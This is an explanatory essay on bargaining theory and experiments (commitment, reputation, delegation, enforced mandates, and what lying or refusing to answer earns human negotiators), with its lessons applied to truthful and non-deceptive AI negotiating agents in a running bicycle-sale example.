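A visible commitment lets the buyer set the price instead of the seller. If the buyer commits to a price *p*, a fraction *p*/100 of sellers accept, and the buyer gains 80 − *p* from each. The average gain, *p*(80 − *p*)/100, is highest at $40, half the buyer's $80 limit. A seller who knows this formula can double the offer to work out the limit, but can't use it to get a higher price because the buyer is committed to the offer.

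In the last row, the buyer has bound itself without telling anyone. Sellers think they face an ordinary buyer, so they ask for $50 or more, and the buyer has to refuse every time. Schelling calls a commitment that the seller can't see or understand "a needless surrender of flexibility".

The commitment to $45 benefits the buyer but wastes about 19 percent of the possible combined surplus. It prevents 35 of the 80 worthwhile deals, though these are the less valuable ones.

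### When both sides bind themselves

The seller can commit too. Schelling argues that if everyone knows both limits and can bind themselves just by announcing a commitment, the first to speak wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. He adds that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because it can't be deterred by a commitment it never hears about. A shop that puts a price tag on a bicycle and doesn't answer emails uses this tactic.

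Vincent Crawford turned the argument into a formal model in 1982. Two negotiators make demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each learns privately how much it would cost to back down, and decides whether to do so. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that it must be possible in any equilibrium when a high cost of backing down is unlikely. This is because each side makes a greedy demand, expecting that the other will probably be able to back down. Occasionally both find that backing down would cost too much, and they fail to agree.

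In a simple model, the buyer and seller simultaneously decide whether to try to commit to demanding 75 percent of the surplus. Each attempt holds with probability *q*. If it fails, that side is free to compromise. If only one commitment holds, that side gets 75 percent and the other gets 25. If neither holds, they split the surplus equally. If both hold, there is no deal. In the bicycle example, a committed buyer would pay at most $42.50 and a committed seller would accept no less than $67.50.

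If both sides try, each expects this share of the surplus:

0.75*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.25*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.5(1 − *q*)² = 0.5(1 − *q*²).

A side that doesn't try, against one that does, expects

0.25*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 − 0.25*q*.

Trying to commit is always better against a side that doesn't try, and it is better against a side that does try if *q* is less than 1/2. Both sides therefore try when *q* is below 1/2. At *q* = 0.4, each expects 42 percent of the surplus, or $21 on the bicycle, and 16 percent of deals fail. Each would get $25 if neither tried, but a side that held back alone would expect only $20.

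More reliable commitments don't solve the problem. When *q* is above 1/2, one side may commit while the other gives way. This avoids all conflict, but the two sides must agree on who gives way. If neither has a claim to go first, each tries to commit with probability 1/(2*q*). Both commitments then hold in a quarter of negotiations, even when *q* is 1, and each side expects 37.5 percent of the surplus.

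The results are harsher when negotiators can demand everything. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), negotiators can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. Either one party gets the whole surplus or, in the only symmetric equilibrium, the two probably fail to agree. In their 2008 version, commitments may fail. Both sides try to claim the entire surplus in the unique equilibrium, as Chlaß and Miettinen explain in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025).

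The simple model shows why if we raise the demand from 75 percent to 100. A negotiator who holds back now gets nothing when the other side's commitment succeeds, so it has nothing to lose by causing a clash. Trying to commit yields 0.5(1 − *q*²), which is more than the 0.5(1 − *q*) from holding back for every *q* between 0 and 1. If commitments hold 90 percent of the time, both sides' commitments hold in 81 percent of negotiations, and those deals fail. A smaller demand is safer partly because it leaves the other side something to gain by giving way.

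These models assume that both agents commit without hearing each other. They suggest that two truthful agents that always keep their word could then be a bad pairing, because neither can back down. In a chat, however, an agent can read the other side's message first. An agent that reads "I am bound to 60" has no reason to bind itself to 45, though it may have a reason to speak first next time.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) assume that commitments expire at random and that negotiators can then make new ones. The result is a war of attrition in which both sides hold out until one side's commitment expires. Some deals that would otherwise fail are therefore only delayed.

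People demand less than any of these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena divide €12 in pairs for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. One player, the proposer, made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, the responder. If the responder refused, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject anything below an amount she chose. A selfish responder should have chosen €10, which would leave the proposer with the same €2 as no deal. Nobody chose that, and most responders asked for about half of the €12.

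When both players could bind themselves, almost everyone had settled on €5 or €6 by the last rounds, and nearly all pairs agreed. Agreement was then about 26 percentage points more likely than in the version without commitments, where responders kept rejecting small offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this pattern.

The result is encouraging, but the students all knew the size of the pot. A buyer and seller with private limits don't know what half the surplus would be, so they have no such obvious figure to settle on. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related study by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose how costly it would be to back down. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible, but many responders chose a lower cost.

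### A reputation for stubbornness

A negotiator that has made no commitment may still benefit as if it had, if the other side thinks it might be unable to concede. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, modify a standard bargaining model so that each side has a small chance of being an "irrational type" that makes one demand and never changes it. Ordinary negotiators can then profit by imitating such a type.

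In the bicycle example, suppose each side thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other will never give in, and each day of delay costs each side 10 percent of what it would gain. The buyer holds out for $42.50 and the seller for $67.50. A seller who gives in gains $12.50, so waiting a day costs the seller $1.25. If the buyer gives in instead, the seller gains $25 more. The seller is willing to wait only if the chance of the buyer giving in that day is at least 1.25/25, or 5 percent. The same calculation applies to the buyer.

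In equilibrium, each flexible side gives in at just the rate that keeps the other willing to wait. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it looks to be stubborn, and after about 92 days only stubborn sides are left. Since a flexible side does just as well by giving in on the first day, it expects only $12.50, and delay wastes half of the $50 surplus.

A more moderate buyer does much better. Suppose it holds out for a price of $50, which gives it 60 percent of the surplus, while the seller still insists on $67.50. The seller now gains $20 by giving in, so a day's delay costs it $2, and winning would bring it only $17.50 more. To keep the seller waiting, a flexible buyer would have to give in at a rate of 11.4 percent a day, compared with 7.1 percent for the seller. A buyer that hasn't given in therefore gains a reputation for stubbornness faster than the seller does, so the seller gives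 in immediately with a probability of about 82 percent. The buyer's expected gain is $26.90 and the seller's is $20.

If the chance of true stubbornness is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the greedier side gives in immediately more than 92 percent of the time. Greedy demands then gain so little that both sides moderate them until they are compatible. For this reason, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare. If there are many possible types, the two sides' shares then depend only on patience. A buyer twice as impatient as the seller gets a third of the surplus and pays $63.33. A software agent doesn't tire of waiting, but it may still have to bargain impatiently if its principal needs the bicycle by Monday.

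These tactics depend on the counterpart mistaking a flexible negotiator for a stubborn one. A truthful agent may still use them, because repeating "I offer 50" says nothing false. A non-deceptive agent may hold out in the hope that the seller gets impatient, but not to make the seller think it is stubborn. Both have trouble if the seller asks, "Are you free to go higher?", because a flexible agent can't say no, as a liar could. A truthful agent that really is bound will say no, so the seller can take a refusal to answer as a sign of flexibility, unless bound agents also have a policy of refusing.

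### Sending an agent that doesn't know the limit

The principal can also keep the limit from the agent. Schelling describes negotiators with instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, such as a messenger sent too far away to consult anyone before time runs out. The bicycle buyer, whose real limit is $80, can tell an agent only "You may pay up to $45." If the seller asks for its maximum, the agent can truthfully say that it has authority to pay up to $45. If the seller asks what the buyer would really pay, the agent can truthfully say that it doesn't know, so no question can get the $80 figure from it.

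Schelling's second kind of delegation gives the agent different incentives from its principal's. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a small accident more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which sending a delegate helped whichever side sent one, when the other side could observe the delegate's incentives.

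An agent that discloses its mandate protects the principal's true limit but reveals a lower one. A seller who learns that the agent can pay $45 will ask for $45, even if $35 would have been acceptable. The principal in the bicycle example still gains $35 at that price, but an agent that keeps citing its mandate is unlikely to do any better. A $45 mandate also misses the same deals as any other commitment to $45. If the principal raises the mandate to $80 to avoid missing them, it hides nothing.

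A softer mandate lets the agent pay up to 45 and requires it to ask its principal about anything higher. This recovers many of the missed deals but gives up the commitment, because the seller can tell the agent to ask the principal, and a truthful agent can't deny that it is able to.

Whether the principal has deceived the seller depends on what the principal said and would do next. "You may pay up to 45" is an order, which is neither true nor false, and the agent reports it accurately. If the principal would lose the bicycle rather than raise the figure, nobody has misled the seller. If the principal always intended to approve $60 after the first agent failed to get a deal, the principal has used an honest agent's true statement to create a false impression. If the principal tells the agent "The bicycle is worth 45 to me", that is a lie.

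A principal's incentive to mislead its own agent depends on how well the agent bargains. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proves that the most a principal can gain by misreporting to an agent equals the agent's "within-range regret", the difference between what the agent achieves after an honest report and the best it could have achieved after any report. If the agent makes the best use of the truth, the principal has no reason to lie to it.

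Suppose a principal in the sealed-offer case has a limit of $80, and its agent always bids exactly the limit it is told. The principal earns an average of $11.34 if it reports its true limit and $15.13 if it reports $61.67, so it gains $3.79 by lying to its own agent. An agent that is told $80 and bids $61.67 on its own removes that incentive.

Dube concludes that a guardrail, meaning a restriction on what an agent may do, can't keep honest reporting optimal if it moves the agent away from its best action but leaves that action reachable through some other report. In one example, the best bid is 50 percent of the principal's true value, but a rule caps the agent's bids at 40 percent of the value the principal reports. The principal can still get the best bid by reporting 1.25 times the true value. Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, and honest reports left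 money unclaimed with every one of them.

Truthful agents should arguably be allowed to withhold their limits. If an agent must answer every question about its limit, its principal has a strong reason to give it a false one, so the principal lies instead of the agent. The principal has less reason to lie if the agent may refuse to answer and may bid below its limit. Some incentive remains, because a false limit that the counterpart believes could still be worth more than a well-chosen bid.

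### Disclosing only to an agent that will do the same

Computer programs might be able to make commitments that depend on each other. In a 2004 paper, Moshe Tennenholtz imagined two players who submit programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can secure cooperation where ordinary players would betray each other. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extend this to private information. Their programs choose what to do and what to reveal after examining the other player's program.

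In the bicycle example, each program could follow this rule: "If your program will reveal its true limit and split the surplus equally, I will do the same. Otherwise I reveal nothing and refuse to trade." If both follow it, the buyer's program reveals $80, the seller's reveals $30, and they trade at $55. If the seller's program instead planned to learn the buyer's limit and demand $79, the buyer's program would not reveal the limit.

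DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others were trying to punish it. These include fully efficient outcomes, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary bargainers with private limits cannot achieve. The results differ because nobody can disclose a false limit in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model. A buyer with a limit of $80 who splits the surplus with every suitable seller averages $16, the same as from the best one-sided commitment, but all 80 worthwhile deals happen instead of 40.

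Their example shows why the condition matters. A country on the verge of war could avoid it by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point and could reveal its location for a sneak attack. The country therefore refuses inspection, and war follows. If it can admit inspectors only when the other side is bound not to attack, it can safely prove its strength.

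Each program's decision depends on the other's, which makes the reasoning circular. A program can avoid this by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but then two programs that would behave identically might fail to cooperate because their code differs. DiGiovanni and Clifton construct more flexible programs that come close to the same equilibria and always finish running. In 2023 they described the transparency and commitment that such programs require as "inaccessible to current systems".

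Two agents known to be truthful and to keep their promises wouldn't need to read each other's code. They could promise to exchange limits and split the difference. But the agents would be exchanging whatever limits their principals had told them. A principal whose limit is $80 and who expects this will report $61.67, because splitting the difference between two reported limits works the same way as the sealed-offer auction. The traders are then back to capturing about 84 percent of the possible gains. The full benefit requires evidence about what the principals want as well as about what the agents say.

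### Mandates that software enforces

Some recent systems bind agents from the outside, so nobody has to trust the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must submit each action with a mathematical proof that the action complies with a contract. A small checking program, the Airlock, blocks any action without a valid proof and returns the reason to the agent. In the worked example, an agent arranging a trip may spend at most $2,000, share information only with the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. The checker can be simple because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

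A bicycle buyer could write a contract that caps its agent's spending at $45 and forbids the agent from disclosing anything about other limits. The seller couldn't then talk the agent into paying $46. This protects the buyer from a gullible agent, but it gives the buyer bargaining power only if the seller can inspect the contract and knows that the buyer can't replace it.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses a market in which both sides use enforced mandates that they can't freely override once talks begin. Even identical mandates may block a deal. Suppose both agents are instructed to leave the buyer 20 percent of the item's value. The seller's agent estimates that value at $90 and charges 0.8 × $90 = $72. The buyer's agent estimates it at $80 and can pay at most 0.8 × $80 = $64. The deal would fail even if the seller could prove that its agent had followed the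 rule exactly.

But proof can make both sides less rigid. In one of Xie's numerical examples, without proof of how the seller's agent sets prices, the seller lets the agent exploit the buyer, and the buyer responds by insisting on 25 percent of the estimated value. With proof, the seller accepts a restrained pricing rule and the buyer insists on only 5 percent. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10, before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the model's parameters, so the example shows only that the effect is possible.

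Xie also distinguishes proofs of what the principal authorised, which data the agent used, and whether the agent followed its rule. None of these proofs shows what the item is worth to the principal. This helps a buyer trying to hold a price of $45, because the agent can prove its mandate without revealing the $80. Xie suggests that a protocol could even check an offer against a secret cap and report only how far the offer exceeded it, although a seller could find the cap by subtraction unless the report were less precise.

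An agent can more easily prove that it is authorised to pay $45 than that its principal won't pay more. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) proposes shared records for purchases such as a block of hotel rooms. Each organisation separately authorises the deal its agents have negotiated, keeps a receipt showing that authority, and sets aside the money or rooms to back the deal. The hotel can then confirm that an acceptance is genuine, but it can't tell from these records whether the buyer has given a second agent a larger budget.

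To rule that out, the principal would need something closer to Schelling's bet, such as a deposit that a program destroys if the principal's account pays more than $45 for this bicycle. The principal could still get around this by asking a friend to buy it.

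## What false claims earn human bargainers

An agent that binds itself to a price doesn't need the other side to believe anything about its limit. Most human negotiators only make a claim about their limit and hope the other side believes it. In models of cheap talk, such claims earn nothing because the other side expects a lie and ignores them. But some real people tell the truth even when a lie would earn them more, which makes everyone's claims more believable, and some give up money to punish liars. Experiments can measure how much a negotiator gains from a false claim and loses once the other side finds out.

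### Two hidden limits and four pots of money

In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (2000), Boles, Croson and Murnighan had 220 business students bargain in anonymous pairs over pots of $27, $47, $25 and $13. In each round, the responder first sent a message by computer. The proposer replied with a message and a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the responder accepted or refused. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a fallback payment, which ranged from $1 to $5 over the four rounds.

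The responder's limit was the fallback payment, and the proposer's was the whole pot, since giving all of it away was no worse than a refusal. Some players could see the other side's figure. Others knew only that the pot was between $10 and $50, or that the fallback was between $1 and $8, so their partner could lie about the exact amount.

The students expected to play two rounds, with a die deciding which one counted for payment. Some of the students who had not known the true figures then learned them. Next, the experimenters announced that there was time for two more rounds with the same partner, so anyone who had lied now faced someone who might know.

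Proposers deceived their partners in 13.6 percent of their chances and responders in 13.9 percent. These rates look low partly because they include players whose partner could already see the figure. Of the 74 proposers with a hidden pot, 25 (about one in three) misled their partner about its size at least once in the first two rounds. Proposers mostly lied outright, such as by stating a false pot size. Responders were more often vague, for example by calling a $2 fallback large. The count also includes proposers who called a stingy offer fair, which is not a claim about a limit.

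### What secrecy earned and what lies added

Keeping the fallback payment secret helped responders. Proposers who could see it offered 41.2 percent of the pot on average. Those who couldn't see it offered 44.4 percent if they would learn it later and 46.6 percent if they never would. On an average pot of $28, secrecy raised the offer by about $0.90 to $1.50. Boles and colleagues think the proposers' uncertainty was enough to produce the higher offers, without stronger threats from the responders.

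There is no sign that lying added to this. Offers were somewhat lower in pairs where the responder lied more (correlation −0.22). The lies may not have caused the lower offers, because a low offer in one round may have provoked a lie in the next. Still, the result fits the prediction that a responder who keeps quiet about a limit does as well as one who misstates it.

Secrecy helped proposers only when the pot was large. With $47 to divide, they offered 44.9 percent to responders who knew the size of the pot and between 38 and 39 percent to those who didn't, a difference of about $3. Offers did not differ reliably for the other three pots. The $3 is an average over honest and dishonest proposers, so it measures the value of secrecy rather than of lying. Proposers who lied more did offer slightly less, but that could have been due to chance.

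In theory, the size of the pot shouldn't have mattered to responders. Someone with a fallback of $3 gains by accepting $9, whether the proposer keeps $4 or $38. A self-interested proposer who knew this would never have needed to offer more than about $8, the highest possible fallback, yet the average offer from the $47 pot was $19. Most proposers evidently cared about fairness or feared that their partner did. A proposer can exploit a responder's concern for fairness by lying about the pot to make a small offer look fair. Cheap-talk models of selfish bargainers leave out this use of lying.

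*Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) tested the prediction that cheap talk has no effect. In its ultimatum game, both sides had imperfect information, and players could discover and punish deception. Contrary to that prediction, lies about private information and threats that a self-interested player would not carry out influenced both offers and responses, in both the short and long term. But influencing offers doesn't necessarily make lying profitable, especially when deceived players can take revenge in later rounds.

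### What it cost to get caught

The third round of the 2000 experiment, with $25 to divide, shows the revenge. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share the proposer tried to keep by the acceptance rate.

| Proposer's conduct in rounds 1 and 2 | Proposers | Average offer in round 3 | Accepted | Proposer's estimated take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived, and the responder found out | 11 | 50.0% | 36% | $4.50 |
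| Deceived, and the responder never found out | 14 | 45.1% | 79% | $10.80 |
| Didn't deceive, and the responder learned the pot | 30 | 47.2% | 77% | $10.20 |
| Didn't deceive, and the responder never learned the pot | 19 | 44.5% | 82% | $11.40 |

Exposed liars offered an even split, more than anyone else offered, but responders still refused most of their offers. Exposure cost them around $6 in this one round. In the best earlier round, the average proposer had gained about $3 from the hidden pot. Even on the generous assumption that a liar's lie produced all of that $3, lying would pay only if the chance of exposure before the next deal were below one half. If exposure would affect several later deals, the chance would have to be lower still.

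Revenge also cost the responders money. A responder who refuses half of a $25 pot and takes a $5 fallback gives up $7.50. Responders who had discovered a lie averaged $6.45 in the third round, against $11.05 for those who had been lied to and never found out. Those who had discovered a lie voiced doubts no more often than those who hadn't, so the liars had little warning. The liars raised their offers somewhat, but not reliably more than liars whose partners hadn't found out, and they rarely apologized.

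The estimate of the penalty is based on 11 exposed liars, about four of whom had their offers accepted, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. The test of whether exposure hurt liars more than honest proposers also fell just short of statistical significance.

Even an undiscovered lie may make the other party less willing to deal with the liar again. On a nine-point scale of how much they would like to deal with their partner again, responders gave an average of 4.88 to proposers who had deceived them and 6.10 to the others. These averages include responders who never learned the truth. Responders also tended to express doubt when the proposer really was lying. They may have sensed the lies or disliked the proposers for other reasons.

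It is unclear how far these results extend beyond students in a laboratory. Proposers took home about $27 and responders about $21. A student can afford to turn down $12.50 out of anger, but a purchasing manager may not turn down half of a $25 million surplus because of an old lie. But the manager could change suppliers, warn colleagues or sue, which the students could not do. The penalty for lying might therefore be smaller or much larger in business.

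The size of the sale may also change how people bargain, and all four of the students' pots were below $50. *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020), a summary of research on eBay, reports that buyers of items listed at under $50 were more likely to pay the asking price than to haggle, and that sellers of cheap items were more likely to accept a first offer than to counter it. Backus and Tadelis take this as a sign that haggling takes a fixed amount of time and trouble whatever the price, and they worry that laboratory bargaining over small sums misses what happens above $50.

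Inexperience also matters. Boles and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which novice negotiators who tried to deceive had more failed deals and no better results, but a professional who has told the same lie many times may be better at it.

### Talking before the sealed bids

People behave more honestly in another kind of experiment, where a buyer and seller can talk before submitting sealed offers in a double auction. As noted earlier, when limits are evenly spread, people who talk first beat the theoretical maximum of 84 percent of the possible gains, especially if they talk face to face. Valley and colleagues attribute the extra gains to "dyadic" strategies, in which the buyer and seller agree on a price that reflects both valuations and then both submit it. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared talking face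 to face, exchanging written messages and not communicating at all. In their explanation, one person's disclosure prompts the other to disclose in return.

Such agreements need a fair amount of honesty, which a later experiment measured. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, gave each seller a cost of 10 or 70 and each buyer a value of 30 or 90, with equal probability. In one treatment, the pairs talked face to face before submitting their offers. Buyers with a value of 30 and sellers with a cost of 70 had little to gain by lying, and 94 percent of them told the truth. Buyers with a value of 90 had much more to gain by claiming 30, as did sellers with a cost of 10 by claiming 70. Of these traders, 56 percent told the truth, 36 percent lied, and 8 percent never gave a clear figure.

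When the stated figures left room for a deal, pairs usually agreed on a price, nearly always about halfway between the figures. The table uses this pattern to estimate what a believed lie was worth to a buyer with a value of 90 who met an honest seller.

| Seller's true cost | Buyer says "90" | Buyer says "30" and the seller believes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Price 50, buyer gains 40 | Price 20, buyer gains 70 |
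| 70 | Price 80, buyer gains 10 | No deal, buyer gains 0 |
| Average gain | 25 | 35 |

The lie raises the buyer's average gain by 10, or 40 percent, even though it prevents every deal with a high-cost seller. If sellers with a cost of 10 walk away whenever they disbelieve the claim, they have to believe it at least 71 percent of the time for the buyer to do better on average by lying. If sellers who disbelieve it instead insist on 50 and the buyer pays that, the buyer does better by lying as long as sellers believe the claim more than a third of the time.

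A trader who claimed a value of 30 or a cost of 70 was usually telling the truth. Among buyers and sellers combined, 94 percent of those with little to gain made this modest claim truthfully and 36 percent of those with a lot to gain made it falsely, so it was true about 94/(94 + 36), or 72 percent, of the time. The cheap-talk prediction is only one half, because everyone who could gain from the lie would tell it. The liars did better than the theory allows because so many other people were honest.

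Possajennikov and Saran found that false claims also did some harm, because traders did not always believe the modest figures and some pairs who could both have gained failed to agree. The worst case is a buyer with a value of 90 who claims 30 and a seller with a cost of 10 who claims 70. They could share a surplus of 80, the largest in the game, but their claims leave no room for a deal. If each lies 36 percent of the time, independently of the other, both will lie in 13 percent of pairs with this value and cost. Honest traders can lose deals too, because a buyer whose value really is 30 makes the same claim as a liar.

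Unlike the setting with evenly spread limits, this one has a double-auction equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade happens. Talk raised the total gains, but not to that equilibrium's level.

The 10-point advantage is probably more than a truthful agent would lose by not lying, because it is the gap between lying and full disclosure, and the agent could also decline to give a figure.

### Why so many people tell the truth

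One likely reason for the honesty is that people dislike lying to another person. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* tested this in a simplified bargaining game and found that more people acted on their true private information when doing otherwise would have required lying to another participant.

The wording of the task can have a similar effect, but only among traders with little to gain from lying. In some sessions without conversation, Possajennikov and Saran asked traders to state their value or cost instead of naming a bid or an ask. The figures led to the same trades and payments under either wording. Asking for a value or cost raised the rate of honest play among traders with little to gain from lying by nearly 10 percentage points in the second half of the experiment. It made no difference among those with the most to gain, who made honest choices only about 7 percent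 of the time under either wording. In conversation, 56 percent resisted the same temptation to lie.

People also misstate their limits when they have nothing to gain by it. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, players kept bidding below their true values even under rules that made truthful bidding their best strategy whatever the other side did. This looks like a habit carried over from ordinary haggling, and it means that how often people bluff is weak evidence that bluffing is profitable.

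A few honest people may explain why talk works so well in bargaining. Saran shows in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* that the standard model can reach the high efficiency seen in the experiments if a small share of traders always tell the truth.

Whether people exploit honest partners matters to anyone sending a truthful agent to bargain. Possajennikov and Saran sometimes matched participants with a computer that always bid its exact value or asked its exact cost. Participants knew this could happen, but not when. On average they did not become greedier, although theory predicted that they would in at least some positions, and the total gains from trade were no lower than without the computers. This is mildly reassuring, though a seller who knew for certain that a particular buyer was honest might behave differently.

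### A round number on eBay

Sellers can reveal eagerness without claiming anything. On eBay, as the discussion of cheap talk noted, items listed at multiples of $100 attract lower offers but sell more often. This finding by Backus and colleagues comes from 10.5 million collectibles listings, priced from $50 to $550, that invited offers. At an asking price of exactly $100, the average first offer was $5.37 lower than at nearby prices, and the final price was $5.58 lower. At $500, first offers were about $39 lower and final prices about $36 lower. An earlier version, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2015), found that offers also came 6 to 11 days sooner, compared with an average wait of 28 days for a first offer.

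Round prices might draw lower offers because careless sellers choose them for worse goods. Buyers can see the photographs and descriptions, whereas the economists had mostly numbers. Backus and colleagues therefore used British listings that also appeared on the American site, where an item listed at £100 has a dollar price that isn't round. If the goods were worse, both groups should have offered less. At £100, the round price lowered British offers by about £2.20 more than American ones, so at least part of the effect comes from the number itself.

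Buyers are right to treat a round price as a sign that the seller is eager to sell. Sellers with round prices were more likely to accept a given offer, and when they refused, they made softer counter-offers. Even very experienced sellers used round prices, which suggests that the practice doesn't simply lose them money.

A rough calculation shows which sellers it suits. Suppose an item listed slightly above or below $100 sells for $79, in line with the average discount on the site. Listed at exactly $100, it sells for $73.50 but 20 percent more often. A seller with a limit of *c* does better with the round price if

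1.2 × (73.50 − *c*) > 79 − *c*,

which holds for any limit below $46. A seller who would take $20 should therefore choose the round number and one who would take no less than $60 should avoid it. Neither gains by imitating the other, so the signal can stay honest without anyone being especially virtuous. A spoken "I can't go below $79" is different, because every seller would like buyers to believe it and it doesn't reduce the number of interested buyers by itself.

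A truthful agent therefore has to choose its prices as carefully as its words. If it refuses to discuss its limit but asks for exactly $100, buyers will still infer something from the round number. It may ask for $103 instead, but doing so only to seem firm would be deceptive.

Messages also help bargainers on eBay, though the evidence doesn't separate true ones from false ones. The German site first allowed messages with offers in May 2016. According to Backus and Tadelis, negotiations then became 7 percent more likely to succeed for people who sent one. The benefit grew for about four weeks and then levelled off, a pattern that Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) link to repeat players learning what to write. Experienced sellers were polite without gushing and pointed out fees that a buyer might not expect, which a truthful agent can also do.

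A truthful agent can also benefit from bargainers' habit of splitting the difference. Bargainers on eBay often offer the midpoint between the last two offers, and Backus and Tadelis report that the other side accepts such offers more readily than slightly more generous ones. A buyer can lower the midpoint by opening lower. If a bicycle seller asks for $90, the midpoint is $65 when the buyer opens at $40 and $55 when the buyer opens at $20. An opening offer that low may annoy some sellers and end the talks, but it involves no lie for the seller to discover later.

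## What refusing to answer costs human bargainers

A bargainer who says "I don't give out my limit" has told no lie that could be discovered, but the refusal may still hurt them. According to disclosure theory, the counterpart may read silence as bad news and change the price. Psychologists have also found that people tend to dislike and distrust someone who openly declines to answer, even if they don't expect the hidden fact to be especially bad.

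### Six answers about a painting

In *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions*, Bradford Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer report eight experiments comparing deflection with honest answers, lies and refusals. In one, described in the Program on Negotiation's *How to Respond to Questions in Negotiation*, participants read a transcript in which a dealer offers a buyer a painting by a dead artist, Jim Brine. The painting is part of a series and is worth much more to someone who owns others from it, as this buyer does. So when the dealer asks whether the buyer is familiar with Brine, an honest answer reveals a lot about how much the buyer would pay.

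Each participant saw one of six replies. The last two columns apply the two standards of honesty to them.

| Reply | What the buyer said | Truthful agent | Non-deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | That they had bought another painting in the series at auction | May | May |
| Refusal | "I'm not prepared to discuss my collection right now." | May | May |
| Lie | "I've never heard of Brine" | May not | May not |
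| Palter | "I'm not a professional collector or anything like that." | May, if true | May not |
| Dodge | That they had also liked some paintings at other galleries | May, if true | Only if it isn't meant to mislead |
| Deflection | "Didn't he pass away recently?" | May | Doubtful |

The buyer who deflected did better financially than the one who answered honestly. Participants also trusted and liked the buyer who deflected more than the one who refused to answer, and were more interested in negotiating with the deflecting buyer again. Lying, paltering and dodging at first worked better than deflection, but when the experimenters told participants that the buyer had hidden something, deflection worked better than all three.

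The order changed because listeners know at once when someone refuses to answer, but don't realize that anything is missing when they hear a lie or a smooth change of subject. The refuser therefore faces the social consequences during the negotiation, while the liar faces them later or not at all.

According to Bitterly and Schweitzer, listeners react to the motive they infer from a reply. A refusal looks like an attempt to hide information, while a question looks like an attempt to get some. Even after the listener learns that the speaker was hiding something, the question may still have been partly curiosity, but it is hard to find an innocent motive for a lie like "I've never heard of Brine." Across the experiments, deflecting with a question harmed a speaker's reputation less than a lie that was discovered, and harmed trust and liking less than a refusal. It sometimes worked better than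 an honest answer, for example when the speaker was asked about their own past untrustworthy behaviour.

If deflection works because the listener mistakes concealment for curiosity, it works by creating a false belief, which is something of a problem for a non-deceptive agent. The owner of a Brine painting probably knows that Brine is dead, but asking about it makes the owner sound like a casual admirer. A truthful agent may still do this, but a non-deceptive agent should ask only what it wants to know, such as "What is the least you would take?"

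That restriction may not matter much. In Wharton@Work's *Why You Need to Learn the Art of Deflection* (2020), Schweitzer advises asking a question on the same subject or one that gets the other person talking about themselves. Participants in the experiments also preferred a related question to an unrelated one, according to the Program on Negotiation. A bicycle buyer who is asked for a limit can follow Schweitzer's advice by asking for the seller's limit, which the buyer honestly wants to know.

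### What a refusal saves

An early version of *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* compared four replies: an honest answer, an open refusal, no response at all, and deflection. The best-liked reply, presumably the honest answer, scored 5.2 for likability on a scale running up to 7, but left the speaker a surplus of about $900. The other three scored 3.3, 4.1 and 4.9, and left surpluses of $3,400, $3,000 and $3,700 respectively. The reply that scored 4.9 is probably deflection, since people liked deflectors better than refusers.

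On that reading, openly refusing to answer saved speakers at least $2,100 compared with answering, but lowered their likability by at least 1.1 points. An agent that is allowed to withhold information gets this kind of gain. Deflecting saved $300 to $700 more than refusing and lowered likability less.

For a single sale, refusing looks much better than answering. Even if half the counterparts had taken offence and walked out, a surplus of $3,000 from each of the others would have averaged $1,500 per negotiation, well above $900. The dislike matters more if the two sides will meet again, or if their agreement leaves details that need goodwill later.

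Deflection may work partly because listeners forget what they asked. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton that most people in the studies never returned to their original question after a deflection, even when they had a financial reason to. A seller's AI agent instructed to find out the buyer's limit can keep asking. By the third time, the buyer's agent will probably have to refuse openly. Deflecting would still have delayed the refusal and perhaps drawn some information from the seller.

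Jokes can serve the same purpose. In another of the experiments, a job candidate who deflected a question about salary with humour kept the hiring manager's good opinion without revealing a figure that could have lowered the offer. Schweitzer suggests answering "How much do you make?" with "Will that impact who pays for coffee?" It isn't clear that people would enjoy such a joke if it came from a purchasing program.

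### Worse than an F

People dislike a refusal to answer partly, but not only, because they guess that the missing fact is unfavorable. Schweitzer makes this inference in the Wharton@Work article, where he says that a job candidate who won't discuss other offers probably has none.

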